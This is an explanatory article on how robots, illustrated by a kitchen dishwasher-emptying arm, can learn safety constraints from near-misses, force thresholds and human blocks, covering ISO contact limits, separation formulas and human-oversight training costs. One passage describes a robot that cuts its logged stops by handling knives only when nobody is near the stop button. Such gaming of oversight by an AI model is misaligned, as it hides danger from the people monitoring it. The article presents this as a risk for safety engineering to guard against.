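# Learning robot safety constraints from near-misses and human interventions instead of accidents

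## Why a robot cannot learn danger by trial and error, and what it can learn from instead

Learning from precursors teaches a robot what is dangerous before it has hurt anyone. A precursor is a recorded event that can come before harm but is not itself harm, such as a person blocking a motion or taking the controls, or a force reading passing a limit. Engineers work out from these events which situations the robot must avoid, then use the result to train or restrict it. The approach matters most for robots that learn by trial and error, because they ordinarily find out that an action is harmful by doing it.

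One example is a robot arm that empties the dishwasher in a family kitchen, putting away plates, glasses and knives while two parents cook and a small child wanders in and out. Startups have begun to test humanoid robots in homes, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* from August 2026, but experts expect wider adoption to take years. A kitchen is also a harder place for a robot than a factory. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people and animals share the space, and that the physical world cannot be reset after a mistake.

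### How trial and error works, and where it breaks

Reinforcement learning, the standard form of trial-and-error learning, involves states, actions, rewards and a policy. A state is the situation at a given moment, including where the arm is, what it holds and where the child stands. An action is something the arm can do next, such as closing the gripper or moving two centimetres to the left. After each action, the robot receives a reward, a number that scores the result, such as one point for a plate on the shelf and a small deduction for every second that passes. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to pick an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that the robot collects more total reward.

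To improve, the robot has to explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes exploration as taking actions that do not look best on current information but help the robot learn about its surroundings. Common methods pick an action at random or treat anything untried as promising, without trying to avoid danger.

When a robot arm holding a knife starts training, nothing in its experience distinguishes swinging the knife through the space where a child's hand is from swinging a spoon through empty air. The reward signal that distinguishes them comes only after the child is cut. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that a robot exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable, and the visit may injure someone. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar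 point about actions: a model-free learner, which learns what to do straight from experience without building a predictive model of the world, has to try a dangerous action, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid it. An arm that has crushed a tomato may learn something that applies to hands, though how much is an empirical question. A robot with a good enough model of the world could in principle work out from safe experience alone that blades cut people, much as chemists avoid compounds to which nobody has ever been exposed.

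The argument also has a mathematical form. Most learning theory adds up a learner's scores, so one terrible round barely affects the average over many rounds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, multiply the scores. Each score is the probability of getting through that round without irreparable harm, so the product is the probability of getting through every round, and a single zero makes it zero. A learner that can only try things is then in a hopeless position, because it cannot tell whether an untried action is excellent or disastrous.

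So they add a mentor whom the learner can ask for help. They prove that in the worst case the learner still either keeps asking at a steady rate forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would. They get a positive result under two further assumptions: advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, and the mentor's policy belongs to a family that is learnable in the ordinary sense. Then the rate of asking falls towards zero, and so does the gap between learner and mentor. A footnote adds that a learner may sometimes be able to detect "close calls", though not the exact probability of disaster. A robot could use these close calls, although their algorithm does not.

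### A constraint is not a large penalty

Suppose the designers already know that a blade must not touch a hand. The obvious way to build this in is a penalty: subtract a large number M from the reward whenever it happens. The child's hand is resting on the counter between the dishwasher and the knife drawer. Reaching straight past it saves a few seconds, worth 1 point, and carries a probability p of a cut. Training on the penalised reward favours the direct route whenever

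$$1 > p \times M.$$

With M at 1,000 and p at 1 in 2,000, the expected penalty is half a point, and the arm goes straight past the hand. Raising M to 10,000 makes the expected penalty 5 points, so the arm goes round. But if the hand is a little further off and p drops to 1 in 20,000, the expected penalty is half a point again, and the arm goes straight. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, contains a small example with this structure, in which a violation is still worth committing under any finite penalty if it is unlikely enough and earns enough reward. Making M enormous creates another problem, because the reward for shelving a plate is then so small by comparison that it almost vanishes from the training signal.

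A constraint instead defines an unsafe set, meaning the states, or pairs of state and action, that the robot must not enter regardless of the reward. For the arm, the set might contain every state in which a blade is within 20 centimetres of a hand, and the arm could not enter those states even to save a few seconds.

Nobody chooses the 1-in-20,000 chance that a penalty produces, even though people may take similar risks in kitchens all the time. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a penalty sets how much performance is traded for safety, and the resulting level of safety is a by-product. Lowering the penalty relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see and contest the relaxing of a 20-centimetre limit to 10. Small risks also accumulate. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) warns against confusing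 a high probability of safety at each step with safety over the robot's whole life. If the arm handles 50 items a day and each carries an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of injury, the chance of at least one injury within a year is about 84%.

Sometimes no size of penalty gives the right behaviour. Ramirez and colleagues show this with the toy problem of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The correct answer is x = arcsin ε, exactly at the limit. If a penalty replaces the limit, the task becomes minimising cos x + c·sin x. Every c below 1 then gives x = π/2, which ignores the limit, and every c above 1 gives x = 0, which is far more cautious than the limit requires. No value of c gives the correct answer. A robot arm with the same problem would brush past people's hands at one penalty setting and stay in the dishwasher at the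 next.

Saunders and colleagues mainly proposed having a person block dangerous actions, but they also tested penalties alone on agents that play Atari video games. In two of the three games, the penalty exceeded anything the agent could earn in a whole game. The agents still never stopped causing what the researchers had defined as catastrophes. In Pong, this was because an agent that avoids a mistake stops having experiences that remind it of the mistake, and so forgets to avoid it. Even after one agent had mastered Pong, the probability its network gave to a catastrophic action kept varying, from one in a billion up to 0.3.

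Researchers also use "constraint" for something weaker, a cap on *expected* cost. The robot maximises its reward subject to $J_C \le d$, where $J_C$ is the average safety cost per run and $d$ is a budget. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that such a budget does not guarantee safety in any single run. A robot arm can stay within the budget on average and still cut someone during one run.

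Penalties remain the right tool for preferences, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge. An arm that is a bit noisy or stacks the bowls badly doesn't need a constraint. The harder problem is that someone has to specify the unsafe set, and a constraint is only as good as that set.

### The events that come before harm

Harm is rarely instantaneous. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* gives the example of a tightrope walker who has lost balance but not yet fallen, and who may already be unable to recover. The unsafe set therefore has to include states from which the robot can no longer avoid harm, and these states are often visible before the harm occurs. In the kitchen, for example, a glass begins to slide in the gripper before it hits the floor.

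The table sets out the kinds of event, with one from the kitchen for each.

| Term | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The outcome to prevent, such as an injury or serious damage | The knife cuts the child's hand |
| Near-miss | Harm was close, and luck or a late correction averted it | The child happens to pull a hand away just before the arm lays a knife on that spot |
| Block | A person stops a proposed action before the robot carries it out | The arm's screen shows the next move, a knife passing over the child's head, and the father rejects it |
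| Takeover | A person steers the robot for a while | The mother grips the arm's handle and guides a heavy glass jug around the child |
| Abort | The robot's own software breaks off a motion under way | The camera loses sight of the child, and the controller halts the arm halfway to the cupboard |
| Threshold crossing | A measured quantity passes a preset limit | A plate jams in the rack, and the wrist sensor registers 40 newtons against a limit of 30 |

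Everything below the first row is a precursor. An intervention is an act by which a person overrides the robot, such as a block, a takeover, or pressing a stop button while the arm is moving. The overseer is the person who watches the robot and can intervene. An event can be both an intervention and a near-miss, as when the mother hits the stop button with the blade three centimetres from the child's fingers. The father's rejection is an intervention but hardly a near-miss, because he made it calmly before anything moved.

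Saunders and colleagues distinguish catastrophes that an agent can still avoid just before they happen from those caused much earlier. Suppose the arm leaves a knife with its handle over the edge of the counter, and ten minutes later the child pulls it down. By then the arm is idle, so a human supervisor has no action to stop or take over, and records of last-second interventions will not include the case.

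Some interventions involve no danger. The father may press stop because the arm has spent forty seconds on one fork and he wants to get at the drawer. The log entry, which lists a time, the joint positions and a stop, can look the same as one for a knife near the child. Saunders and colleagues expect an overseer to distinguish danger from poor performance, since a learning car may drive slowly but must never hit a pedestrian. A stop button does not record that distinction. A learner that treats every stop as a sign of danger will classify slow, careful fork-handling as unsafe, which may make the arm move faster. Research systems also mix the two. Gao and colleagues point out that ThriftyDAgger, which decides when a robot should ask a person to take over, estimates the risk of failing the task, not the risk of hurting anyone.

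### What rules, demonstrations and simulation leave out

Learning from precursors to accidents is worthwhile mainly because safety knowledge is hard to get from other sources. Even a little prior knowledge helps a lot, though. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. It takes very little knowledge to see that the book is safer.

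Written safety rules fail in situations their writers did not anticipate. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm obeys its collision rule by keeping clear of the pitcher, but the cord drags the pitcher off the table. Large pretrained models may help, since they have learned from a vast amount of text about what is dangerous. Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, tested six of them on tasks in which a harmless request hides a hazard. In one task, somebody needs the chopping board, and the only free place for the knife lying on it is a child's toy box. The models put the knife in the toy box in 4 of 240 episodes when they gave a single answer or a complete plan, but in 69 of 120 when they controlled a robot step by step.

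Across all eleven tasks, the models had flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of the unsafe episodes, so much of the problem was failing to act on that information. The overall rise in unsafe behavior from chat to robot control came entirely from the three open-weight models. The three closed models showed no measurable increase, though one, Claude Fable 5.2, acted unsafely in 11% to 31% of episodes, depending on the setting.

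Safe demonstrations show the robot what to do but not what to avoid. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) infers what to avoid by simulating random alternatives to what the demonstrator did and keeping those that would have taken less effort. It assumes that each of these must have broken a rule, because otherwise the demonstrator would have chosen it. This works if people act optimally, but a father who carries knives the long way round out of habit would teach the arm that the short way is forbidden. Demonstrations can also be unsafe without anybody noticing. In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on people's unfiltered demonstrations of wiping a simulated countertop. The policy finished the job in every run but avoided damaging anything in only 35% of them.

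They could see the damage because they had added it to the simulator. Most simulators do not model damage, so a robot cannot learn about breakage by practising in them. The software they added gives each object a health score that drops when force, heat or water passes a limit for that object. In tests on a real arm, with 20 trials per method, filtering out the damaging demonstrations cut unsafe behaviour from 75% to 15%. But the damage formulas are approximations with limits that people set by hand, and the scores cover only objects and the robot, not people. Saunders and colleagues judged in 2017 that simulating people accurately was infeasible for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

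The main advantage of precursors is that they come from the actual kitchen, with the actual child in it. Whether they are useful for safety depends on two questions.

A person may stop the robot when there is no danger, as happened with the slow fork, and an hour with no events in the log may only mean that neither parent was watching.

Reducing near-misses and interventions may not reduce harm. Gao and colleagues observe that fewer interventions may lower costs while withholding help that safety requires. A robot arm that loses reward for every stop could also reduce the number of stops by handling knives only when nobody is near the stop button. Its log would improve every month, so near-misses can stand in for accidents in the statistics only if somebody has checked that injuries fall as well.

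## Choosing which events to record and where to set the thresholds

The arm's controller already measures forces and joint positions many times a second in order to move the arm, so the engineers' first task is mainly to decide which readings to record as events. If they set a force limit too low, the log fills up with records of plates knocking against racks, but if they set it too high, the log stays empty until somebody nearly gets hurt.

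### What each signal captures

The frequencies in this table are rough expectations for a family kitchen, not measurements.

| Signal | What triggers it | How often | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force | A wrist sensor registers a push above a limit | Very often, since racks and drawers push back | Contact further up the arm; blades, which cut at low force |
| Joint torque | The load on a joint differs from what the controller expects | Often, including when an object is heavier than expected | Light contact, especially close to the joint |
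| Distance and closing speed | A person is too near, or the gap is shrinking too fast | Often in a small room | People hidden from the camera; falling objects |
| Protective stop | A safety function halts the arm automatically | Depends on the limits built into it | Anything below those limits |
| Abort | The software loses sight of something or finds no clear path | Sometimes, often for harmless reasons | Dangers that the software has no model of |
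| Human stop | A person presses the button | Rarely | Whatever happens while nobody is watching |

Force and torque sensors detect contact only after it has begun. The torque also depends on how far the contact is from the joint. A 10-newton push produces 7 newton-metres at a joint 70 centimetres away, but only 1 newton-metre at a joint 10 centimetres away, where friction can easily hide it.

Distance gives earlier warning, particularly together with closing speed, the rate at which the gap between arm and person shrinks. A hand resting 60 centimetres from the gripper may stay there for hours, but if the hand and the arm approach each other from that distance at a combined 2.5 metres per second, they meet in about a quarter of a second.

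Protective stops are the easiest events to collect because the safety equipment already produces them, but many are uninformative. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) studied factory robots that stop when a person enters a protective field around them. A large field extends into areas where people are only walking past, and each passer-by stops the robot. The researchers therefore used a camera to distinguish people working with the robot from passers-by. A kitchen arm would need something similar to distinguish a child reaching for the gripper from a father walking to the fridge.

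A person can stop a robot because of a danger that no sensor measures, such as a jug about to tip, so it makes sense to record human stops alongside the automatic signals. Airlines similarly collect both flight data and crew reports.

### Force limits and the evidence behind them

Engineers can take a starting value for force from ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2, whose current edition is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the finished application, including the tool and the workpiece.

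The contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share space with people. Part 2 now contains most of its requirements, according to the introduction to the British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the documents and reports that the values of the contact limits did not change. The annex that contains these limits is advisory, while the annex with the formula for separation distance is binding. ISO has not withdrawn the 2016 specification, but its catalogue entry, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), marks it for revision. Work on a successor about biomechanical thresholds began in June 2025, according to the project page for DIN's *Collaborative Safety*.

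None of this binds the maker of a kitchen arm. ISO 10218 excludes consumer products and assumes that the people near the robot are working adults. Its numbers are still the best-documented starting point. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, prints the full table, including these rows:

| Body region | Force when trapped | Force in a brief impact | Peak pressure when trapped |
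|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190 to 300 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120 to 170 N/cm² |
| Face | 65 N | No value; the layout should rule out contact | 110 N/cm² |

A force of 140 newtons is roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. The robot has to stay below both the force limit and the pressure limit.

The pressure limits come from DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, in which researchers pressed a probe with steadily rising force against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find when the pressure became painful. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three in four of these people would already feel some pain at that pressure. For example, at the pad of the index finger on the weaker hand, the median person felt pain at 185 N/cm², and the limit is 270 N/cm². *A Statistical Model to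 Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* describes the specification as allowing no load beyond the onset of pain, which is a little stricter than the actual limits.

The force limits are based on injury instead. They come from a review of 180 publications and mark the onset of injuries too slight to reach level 1, "minor", on the Abbreviated Injury Scale.

The pressure limits are low enough that an adult whose skin reaches one is usually still unhurt, so the event can be used as a precursor. The pain study produced 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements. But its youngest volunteer was 18, and the same pressure might already harm a small child.

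A knife also shows why force alone is a poor signal. Suppose a blade touches skin along one centimetre of an edge 0.05 millimetres wide. The contact area is 0.005 square centimetres, so a push of 2 newtons produces 400 N/cm², twice the pressure limit for the back of the hand. A force threshold of 30 newtons would miss this contact.

A force limit can also become a speed limit, which the arm can respect before it touches anyone. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) outlines the conversion. The body region behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$, and the energy of the impact must not compress it past the force limit $F$:

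$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \quad\text{so}\quad v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_r m_h}{m_r + m_h}.$$

Here $v$ is the impact speed, and $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body region. With 4 kilograms for the arm, 0.6 kilograms for a hand, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and a force limit of 280 newtons, the arm may move at up to about 1.4 metres per second. For a face, with the same stiffness, a head of 4.4 kilograms and a force limit of 65 newtons, the maximum is about 0.16 metres per second. A speed that is acceptable around hands is therefore far too high when somebody bends down to look into the dishwasher.

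### How far away the arm has to stay

The separation limit answers a different question: how close can a person be if the arm must be able to stop before they touch? In the version that Bajrami and colleagues use, the minimum distance $S$ is

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a} + C.$$

The first term is how far the person moves, at speed $v_h$, while the arm reacts for a time $t_r$ and brakes for a time $t_s$. The next two terms are how far the arm moves while reacting and while braking, given its speed $v_r$ and deceleration $a$. The last term, $C$, covers sensor error and the distance a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it.

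Suppose the kitchen arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. It then needs 0.2 seconds and 5 centimetres to stop. The standard speeds are 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2.0 for a reaching hand, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) sets out. With a reaching hand and 10 centimetres for $C$,

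$$S = 2.0 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.80 \text{ metres}.$$

Three quarters of that distance comes from the person's movement. Slowing the arm still helps, because a slower arm stops sooner and the person has less time to move. The distance would be 1.40 metres at an arm speed of 1 metre per second and 0.54 metres at 0.25 metres per second.

The result also shows that a fixed limit, such as 20 centimetres between blade and hand, works only when the hand is nearly still. A reaching hand covers that distance in 0.1 seconds, before this arm has begun to brake.

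A distance threshold depends heavily on assumptions such as how fast a person can move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a top human speed of 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small. With that robot's reaction and stopping times, the part of the distance that allows for the person's movement is 18 centimetres, compared with 46 centimetres at the standard 2.0 metres per second.

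The inputs also change as the robot wears or carries heavier loads. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), slower reactions, weaker brakes and less certain sensing together raise the required distance from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres. A robot 2 metres from a person, which was just far enough away before, would then be about 0.86 metres too close.

An 80-centimetre zone would fill much of a kitchen, and a family would cross into it all day. Factories have the same problem on a larger scale. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) replaces the fixed zone with spheres around each link of the arm. The spheres grow as the robot speeds up and shrink as it slows. Production still took 11% longer than without safety interventions. Each crossing means only that the arm might not have stopped in time if the person had lunged towards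 it, so most crossings are false alarms.

### One force trace, two thresholds

The choice of threshold is easiest to see on a single recording. Imagine these peaks in one minute of readings from the arm's wrist sensor:

| Time | Peak force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 18 N | A plate sticks in the rack, then comes free |
| 15 s | 34 N | The arm pushes the cutlery drawer shut |
| 27 s | 27 N | The gripper nudges the mother's back |
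| 38 s | 3 N | A knife tip touches the father's oven glove |
| 51 s | 120 N | The arm pins the father's hand against the drawer |

A threshold of 15 newtons records four events but misses the knife event. Two of the four involve a person, and only the pinned hand comes close to harm. A threshold of 100 newtons also misses the knife event and records only the pinned hand, where the force was not far below the limit of 140 newtons.

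Suppose the arm exceeds 15 newtons 400 times a day and 100 newtons once a month. A 15-newton threshold would record too many events for anyone to review, most of them from racks and drawers. With a 100-newton threshold, it would take more than four years to collect 50 examples. No threshold on force alone solves this, because the drawer produced a higher reading than the nudge in the back.

Separate thresholds for recording and stopping are useful because a low recording threshold mainly uses more storage, whereas stopping interrupts the work. The stopping threshold must also be well below the force that the robot may never exceed, since force keeps rising while the arm brakes. In an example from *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), a guide from DGUV's research institute, IFA, the robot detects a collision at 50 newtons, while the impact limit for the back of the hand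 is 250. The log should therefore include the peak force as well as the threshold crossing, because two collisions that both trigger a stop at 50 newtons are very different if one peaks at 55 and the other at 240.

Engineers who keep the continuous readings can also change the threshold later. Bajrami and colleagues recorded how people moved around two factory robots over several shifts, then replayed the movements against different sizes of protective field. For each size, they counted the stops it would have caused and weighed the time lost to stops against the time lost to slower motion. Every candidate size satisfied the separation formula at the maximum speed set for it, so they did not have to trade safety for less delay. The method cut the protective distance for one robot from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, and productivity rose by 9% on average across the two sites.

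Engineers could use the same replay to set a recording threshold, but they would score the thresholds differently. Reviewers would first mark which moments were really dangerous in a sample of the recording that includes stretches with no alarm. The engineers would then count how many dangerous moments and how many harmless ones each threshold would record.

### Tasks that need contact

A single force limit does not work for some tasks. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) calls a task contact-rich when it requires sustained, changing contact in which motion and force depend closely on each other. Cutting vegetables and massaging a person are contact-rich tasks, but picking up a plate and putting it down is not, because the grip stays the same.

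In these tasks, the robot has to apply force, as when it presses a knife through a carrot. If every push above 15 newtons counts as a danger signal, a safety critic (a learned function that estimates the probability of a future violation) will rate successful cutting as unsafe, and the robot may learn to hover above the chopping board. Small position errors also produce large forces when the surface is stiff. If the stiffness is 75 newtons per millimetre, moving one millimetre too far adds 75 newtons.

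Zhang and colleagues instead describe limits that vary with the place and the phase of the task, and that cover the size of the force, how fast it rises and how long it lasts. The arm might be allowed 40 newtons while it presses a blade through a carrot, 5 newtons on a cable, and almost none on anything the camera cannot identify. To apply these limits, the robot must identify what it is touching, and the survey notes that the models that would provide this information still often get force limits and regions wrong.

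### What to write down, and how to count

A bare entry such as "protective stop, 18:42" is of little use to a learner. A useful record of the pinned hand would hold:

- **The seconds before the event**, with camera images, forces and positions. The recording should reach back to when the arm chose the motion. At 0.5 metres per second it takes three seconds to cross a counter 1.5 metres wide, so five to ten seconds is a sensible minimum.
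- **The action proposed**, for example pushing the drawer shut at 0.5 metres per second.
- **The action executed**, for example the same push at 0.2 metres per second, after the safety software had slowed it down.
- **The trigger**, meaning the sensor and its threshold at that moment, or the person who pressed stop.
- **The outcome**, including the peak force, the closest distance and any injury.

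The proposed and executed actions both matter because safety software often changes the proposed action before the robot executes it. For example, if the policy proposes a fast push and the software slows it down, a learner trained only on the executed action may classify slow pushes as dangerous.

Even a full record does not establish what went wrong. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup, which could result from an outdated estimate of the cup's position, an unsuitable grip or a late movement. Engineers can tell these causes apart only if they recorded evidence from each component.

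The log also has to include exposure, the amount of activity in which an event could have happened, such as hours of operation or number of motions. Suppose the arm has 12 near-misses in 12,000 motions in March, and 8 in only 4,000 motions in April because the family was away. The number of near-misses fell, but the rate doubled from 1 to 2 per thousand motions. The log should also record different kinds of exposure separately, such as knife motions with a person within a metre, since a thousand motions in an empty kitchen provide very little evidence about the risk to the child. If 3,000 independent motions pass without a near-miss, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

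Recording all this in a home means filming a family. Even in factories, Bajrami and colleagues found no test customers beyond their two partner companies, partly because of uncertainty about data protection. A household robot could record forces and joint positions continuously and save video only around detected events, but reviewers would then have no video of dangerous moments the robot failed to detect.

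According to Zhang and colleagues, detailed contact data on failures and near-misses are scarce, which is one reason why safety lags in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into robot movements. Gao and colleagues point out that real attempts are expensive and that failed ones can damage objects. Companies may also keep their data private. Non-disclosure agreements, for example, prevented Bajrami and colleagues from publishing theirs in full. Zhang and colleagues call for curated collections of contact data and standard measures of force and violations. Without such standards, a laboratory that logs every push above 15 newtons cannot combine its counts with those of one that starts at 100 newtons, unless both have kept the original force traces.

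## Having a person block dangerous actions before they happen

A person watching a robot can block a dangerous action without first choosing a force or distance threshold. For example, a father can stop a robot from passing a knife over his child's head without knowing how many centimetres would be too close. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues developed a training procedure that uses such interventions. They tested it on Atari games with small neural networks, so the success rates are now mostly of historical interest, but their estimate of how much human time the procedure takes still applies to any robot that learns from blocked actions.

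### From a person's decisions to a blocker

The robot learns by trial and error as usual, except that every action has to get past a person first:

1. The person sees the current state and the proposed action. In the kitchen, the arm's screen might show the child at the counter and the planned path of the knife.
2. If the action is acceptable, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the person sends a safe action instead, such as lifting the knife straight up.
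3. After a block, the learner receives a penalty in place of the usual reward. Without the penalty, it would collect the reward for the safe substitute, and nothing would discourage it from proposing the dangerous action again.
4. The software stores the state, the proposed action and the person's decision.

The stored decisions are then used to train a blocker, a classifier that imitates the person. For each state and proposed action, it outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when the person is more likely to block the action. Once the blocker does well on decisions held back from its training, it permanently replaces the person.

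The blocker rejects every action that scores above a threshold. Since a miss can injure someone and a false alarm only wastes time, Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold, at which the blocker also rejects many harmless actions. They then raise it only until the learner has enough freedom to learn the task.

The blocker also needs a substitute for each action it rejects. In Pong, the substitute was always to move up, and in Space Invaders it was the same move without firing. In Road Runner, the learner had to choose again, and the action that looked least dangerous was always allowed, so one action could get through even if all of them were bad. A kitchen arm has no substitute that is safe in every situation. Holding still is usually a good choice, but if the arm has pinned a hand against a drawer, holding still keeps up the pressure.

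### The results in three Atari games

An Atari character's death does no real harm, so the researchers designated certain game outcomes as catastrophes. Two of them watched for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. The blocker then monitored the game for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes with blocking |
|---|---|---|
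| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The character dies on the first level | 0.0001 per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking did not seem to hinder learning, since the blocked agents improved faster and scored higher than agents that received only penalties. The Pong blocker also worked unchanged on other learners, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

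Road Runner was harder because there are more ways to die in it. An early version of the blocker worked well at first, but the learner later reached situations that the blocker misclassified, and the death rate climbed. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had labelled, then retrained the blocker. The death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

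These labels came from people who had designed the experiment and knew what to look for. A tired parent who loses focus or presses the button a moment late will probably produce worse labels.

The labels also cover only what the learner did while the person was watching. A blocker trained only on a new arm's clumsy reaches may misclassify the fast, practised ones that come later. Saunders and colleagues suggest having the person label more actions when the learner's behaviour starts to change.

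### Why the blocker has to stay

Penalising the learner for every dangerous proposal may not be enough to make the blocker unnecessary. The penalty-only agents described earlier never stopped causing catastrophes, even though a person had blocked their catastrophic actions at first.

Forgetting was one possible reason. Another was that these agents sample their actions from probabilities the network supplies, so they occasionally choose a bad action even when its probability is small. To separate the two explanations, the researchers counted how often the Pong learner that had a blocker still proposed a catastrophic action. They repeated the count with the randomness removed, with learning switched off (a learning rate of zero), and with both changes.

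| Catastrophic proposals per game | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of action | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the top-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning. Switching off learning cut the rate to a quarter, and removing the randomness as well cut it to zero. This suggests that forgetting was the main cause.

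A kitchen arm that keeps learning in the home would therefore need a person to block its dangerous actions for as long as it learns. The manufacturer could instead freeze the policy before delivery, but then the arm could not adapt to the family's kitchen, and it can still make mistakes in situations that its training did not cover.

### What the labels cost

The person's time is the main obstacle to using this procedure on a real robot. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

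$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the blocker needs. In Pong, a judgement took 0.8 seconds on average, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophic examples were enough:

$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}.$$

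The ratio was this low because an untrained agent blunders into the forbidden zone all the time. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and the ratio rose to about 100,000. If the person had started watching an agent that was already this good, the same 120 examples would have taken

$$0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9{,}600{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 111 \text{ days}$$

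of watching without a break, all to teach the blocker that the paddle should stay away from the bottom of the screen. A more careful learner makes the blocker more expensive to train.

Similarly, in Space Invaders, after a person had blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, it stayed at the left edge of the screen for many games and never went under the other two barriers. Collecting examples under those barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right.

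For the kitchen arm, suppose that each observation is one complete motion, such as carrying a knife from the rack to the drawer, and that a parent needs 2 seconds to judge it. Suppose also that one proposed motion in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the blocker needs 1,000 dangerous examples, because there are far more ways to hurt someone in a kitchen than to enter a zone in Pong. Then

$$2 \times 1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 2{,}000{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 556 \text{ hours},$$

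or about 14 weeks of full-time work. The arm would also have to propose a million motions. At 500 a day, that would take five and a half years, so a manufacturer would have to combine the labels from many homes. If only one proposal in 100,000 were dangerous, the labelling alone would take about 28 years of full-time work.

In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot hand with 16 joints in about 8,000 steps on most tasks and about 50,000 on the longest. My rough guesses are that a person would need 2 seconds to check each step and that one proposed action in 1,000 would be dangerous. Checking every step would then take 4 to 28 hours, which may be practical and would protect people during training. But these runs would contain only 8 to 50 dangerous examples, which is very few for training a blocker.

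Learners that need less data help somewhat. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues first showed a simulated drone how to land, then overrode it whenever it went wrong (*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, 2018). The drone needed 32% less data on average than with demonstrations alone. Even if the same saving applied to the kitchen labels, the 556 hours would only fall to about 380.

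Producing dangerous examples on purpose saves far more time. Saunders and colleagues had suggested using learners that seek out catastrophes early, for instance in simulation. In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead spoiled good demonstrations by lowering the gripper into the table, loosening its grip so that the object slipped, or steering a knife towards a person's hand. They did this mostly in simulation, where software could label each result from the recorded contacts and falls. Of their 25,434 labelled examples, 7,392 were hazardous, which makes $\rho$ about 3.4. With that ratio, the estimate for the kitchen arm drops from 556 hours to just under 2.

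People can only stage dangers they have thought of. Shan and colleagues' detector had a balanced accuracy of 92.1% on new examples, but only 75.9% on four tasks missing from its training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hazards the detector catches and the share of safe motions it lets through.

### Which dangers a person can stop in time

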